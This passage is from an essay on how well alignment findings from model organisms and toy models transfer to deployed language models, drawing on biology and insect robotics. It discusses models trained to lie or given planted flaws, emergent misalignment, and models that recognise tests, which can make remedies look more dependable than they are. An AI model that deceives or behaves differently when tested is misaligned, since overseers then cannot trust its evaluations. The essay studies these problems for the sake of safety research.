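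A model organism of misalignment could mislead in the same way. If researchers train a model until it lies as a naturally flawed model does, the resemblance is only weak evidence that the lying has the same cause in both. Misbehaviour that nobody trained for, as in emergent misalignment, is better evidence because researchers did not shape it to match an example.

Alignment researchers with access to a model's weights have the measurements that worm biologists lack. They know the strength of every connection, can record every activation, and can rerun the same input under identical conditions. They still can't explain most of what a large language model does, so missing measurements can't be the only obstacle to understanding a complex network.

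The worm has also been very useful without a simulation. Biologists followed its cells as it developed and learned how a body controls which cells divide and which die. Much of this also applies to people and to cancer. The findings transferred because evolution had preserved the mechanisms, even though nobody could predict the worm's behaviour.

### Insect robots and alignment research compared

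Few researchers have written about insect robots and alignment together, so the comparison and proposed tests below are mostly inferences from the separate histories of the two fields.

| | Insect robots | Toy models | Model organisms of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they share with the target | Some ideas copied from animals | Similar calculations on a tiny scale | Often the same design, sometimes most of the same weights |
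| Where the behaviour comes from | A person wired each layer | Training on invented data | Training on ordinary text, then on a chosen flaw |
| What is simplified | The agent | The agent and its world | The origin of the flaw, and often the test |
| What researchers can check against | Living insects and people | Current language models | Current language models, but not future ones |
| What later work can reuse | Some design principles | Vocabulary and methods | Methods, training data and public weights |

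The comparison fails most clearly on shared mechanisms. In Levy and Currie's terms, Brooks's robots were constructed models of insects, and toy networks are constructed models of language models. A model organism is closer to a specimen. If Anthropic plants a flaw in a copy of Claude, the copy has the same design as the Claude people use and may have nearly the same weights, whereas Brooks had nothing that similar to a person.

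Some philosophers doubt that artificial networks can be model organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) points out that networks share no evolutionary history with animals, so it is unclear which animals a finding would apply to. This is a serious objection to using a network as a stand-in for a brain, but a much weaker one to using one language model as a stand-in for another, because two language models can have the same design, training text and starting weights.

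Researchers plant the flaw in a model organism deliberately, so it may not have the same mechanism as a flaw that arises by accident. Medical researchers often make a similar compromise when they choose an animal for its symptoms without knowing whether the disease has the same cause as in people. Soligo and colleagues showed that different planted flaws could share a direction in a model's activations. The next test would be to find such a direction in a model organism and remove the same direction, without further adjustment, from a related model that had acquired a similar flaw by accident. If that reduced the misbehaviour much more than removing random directions of the same size, the planted and natural flaws would probably share part of their mechanism.

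Even if a small model and a larger one share a mechanism, a result from the small one might not hold in the larger one, which could also have an ability that changes the outcome. Similarly, people had cells that reacted to TGN1412, while the monkeys' cells did not. The ability to recognise tests is an obvious candidate in models. Researchers should therefore measure how the whole model behaves after a remedy, as well as whether the expected part has changed.

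Unlike Brooks, who had no comparable series of robots, alignment researchers can also train the same flaw into models of increasing size, as they have with emergent misalignment, and test whether a fix becomes less effective in larger ones. They can do this because the same training method works at almost any size.

The most useful test here is a prediction that researchers register before they have the larger model's results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remedy removes 60 per cent of misbehaviour in a model with 1 billion weights, 50 per cent in one with 4 billion and 40 per cent in one with 16 billion. Each fourfold increase in size lowers the figure by 10 percentage points, so the researchers would predict 30 per cent at 64 billion and 20 per cent at 256 billion. They would publish these predictions, with a margin of error, before running the experiment.

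If the predictions held, the researchers would have evidence that the remedy worked beyond small models, and a warning that it might stop working at about 4 trillion weights, where the same line reaches zero. If the 64-billion model showed no improvement, something had changed that had not been visible in the smaller models. Either result would be more useful than a test of the remedy at only one size.

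Biologists' experience with simplified environments supports a compromise between Brooks and his opponents. Standard breeds and cages made mouse experiments easier to repeat but made the animals less representative. Some medical researchers now deliberately expose laboratory mice to more microbes, because tightly controlled experiments can be a poor guide to treating patients. These researchers started with a simplified world and put complications back later, which Brooks said the early robot builders never managed to do.

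Alignment researchers could add complications one at a time. They could train the toy network on features that are related to each other, then on features taken from real text, and record when the pentagon or the mixed neurons disappear. For a model organism, they could move from invented workplaces to tasks based on real records, with simulated tools so that nobody was harmed. They would learn little about deployed models from a finding that disappeared after the first complication. If a finding disappeared only after a particular change, they would at least know what it depended on.

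Brooks could check his progress against insects and people, which already existed. Steel's method needs only partial comparisons with the target system. For example, researchers could not experiment on living people with aflatoxins, but they could use human cells. Nobody can make even partial comparisons with the future systems that worry alignment researchers most.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) expects those future systems to differ greatly from language models. They would keep learning throughout their lives, have drives of their own and perceive the world in ways that people might not be able to understand. It might then be infeasible to explain how they work internally. Minai argues mainly by analogy with animals, which doesn't show that developers will build such systems. But even a smaller change in design could make earlier findings obsolete.

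Researchers can partly test whether findings from simpler models apply to more complex ones, because companies release more capable models every few months. They can check each new model against what they predicted from the previous ones. They should include models that differ in kind as well as size, such as one with a new design or one that continues to learn after its release. If their predictions held across several such changes, that would be a reason to trust the next one. It would not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who are concerned with a system too powerful to test safely.

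Results can also build on one another, which seldom happened in insect robotics. Fruit flies became useful partly because laboratories shared strains, databases and tools. A method for switching on chosen genes in particular cells began in flies and later spread to frogs, zebrafish and mice.

A model with public weights is even easier to share than a fly, because every copy is identical. But frontier models change much faster than flies have since 1915, and a language model from 2023 is no longer a good example of one. Facts about a particular model go out of date quickly, so the field needs methods that also work on later models. To test this, one group could publish a method for finding hidden flaws, and another could try it on a new family of models without the inventors' help. If the second group needed nearly as much time as the first, the field would be starting again with each generation,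 much as the robot builders did.

Researchers who choose a model system for convenience also risk choosing an unrepresentative one. Biologists tend to choose animals that breed quickly and live easily in laboratories, and critics complain that these animals often lack the complicated life cycles of other species. Alignment researchers often choose small public models that they can retrain in an hour. These may be the models least likely to detect that they are being tested, which would make remedies look more dependable than they are.

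### How much the chance of transfer matters

A simple calculation shows why a developer should care about transfer as well as success in the laboratory. Suppose a remedy works on a model organism. Let t be the chance that the finding transfers to the deployed model, s the chance that the remedy succeeds there if it does, and b the chance that it succeeds even if the finding does not transfer. The overall chance of success is

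P = t·s + (1 − t)·b

With invented values, the results are:

| t | s | b | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

In the second row, researchers have halved the remedy's failure rate when the finding transfers, but the overall chance of success barely rises. In the third row, the remedy is the original one but the finding is more likely to transfer, and the gain is nearly ten times as large.

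The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of improving transfer, because t rises by 0.3 and s by only 0.05. If t also rose by 0.05, P would be 0.54, which is still better than 0.525. In general, a small increase in t raises P by s − b times as much, and a small increase in s raises it by t times as much. Here those factors are 0.8 and 0.5, so improving transfer raises P more than an equal improvement in the remedy. If t were already 0.9 and s only 0.6, the factors would be 0.5 and 0.9, and researchers would gain more by improving the remedy.

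The chance of transfer also falls with each step. Brooks's path from insect to iguana to cat to human had three steps. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, all three would work about 51 per cent of the time. An alignment finding may need to transfer from a small model to a current frontier model and then to a future one. With the same chance at each step, it would transfer both times in 64 per cent of cases.

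Nobody knows the value of t for any important alignment method. Testing a method doesn't make it transfer, but it can reveal a failure while the developer still has other options. Suppose the developer in the table's first row could learn in advance whether the finding transfers, and had another remedy that would work 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The chance of success would rise from 0.50 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.
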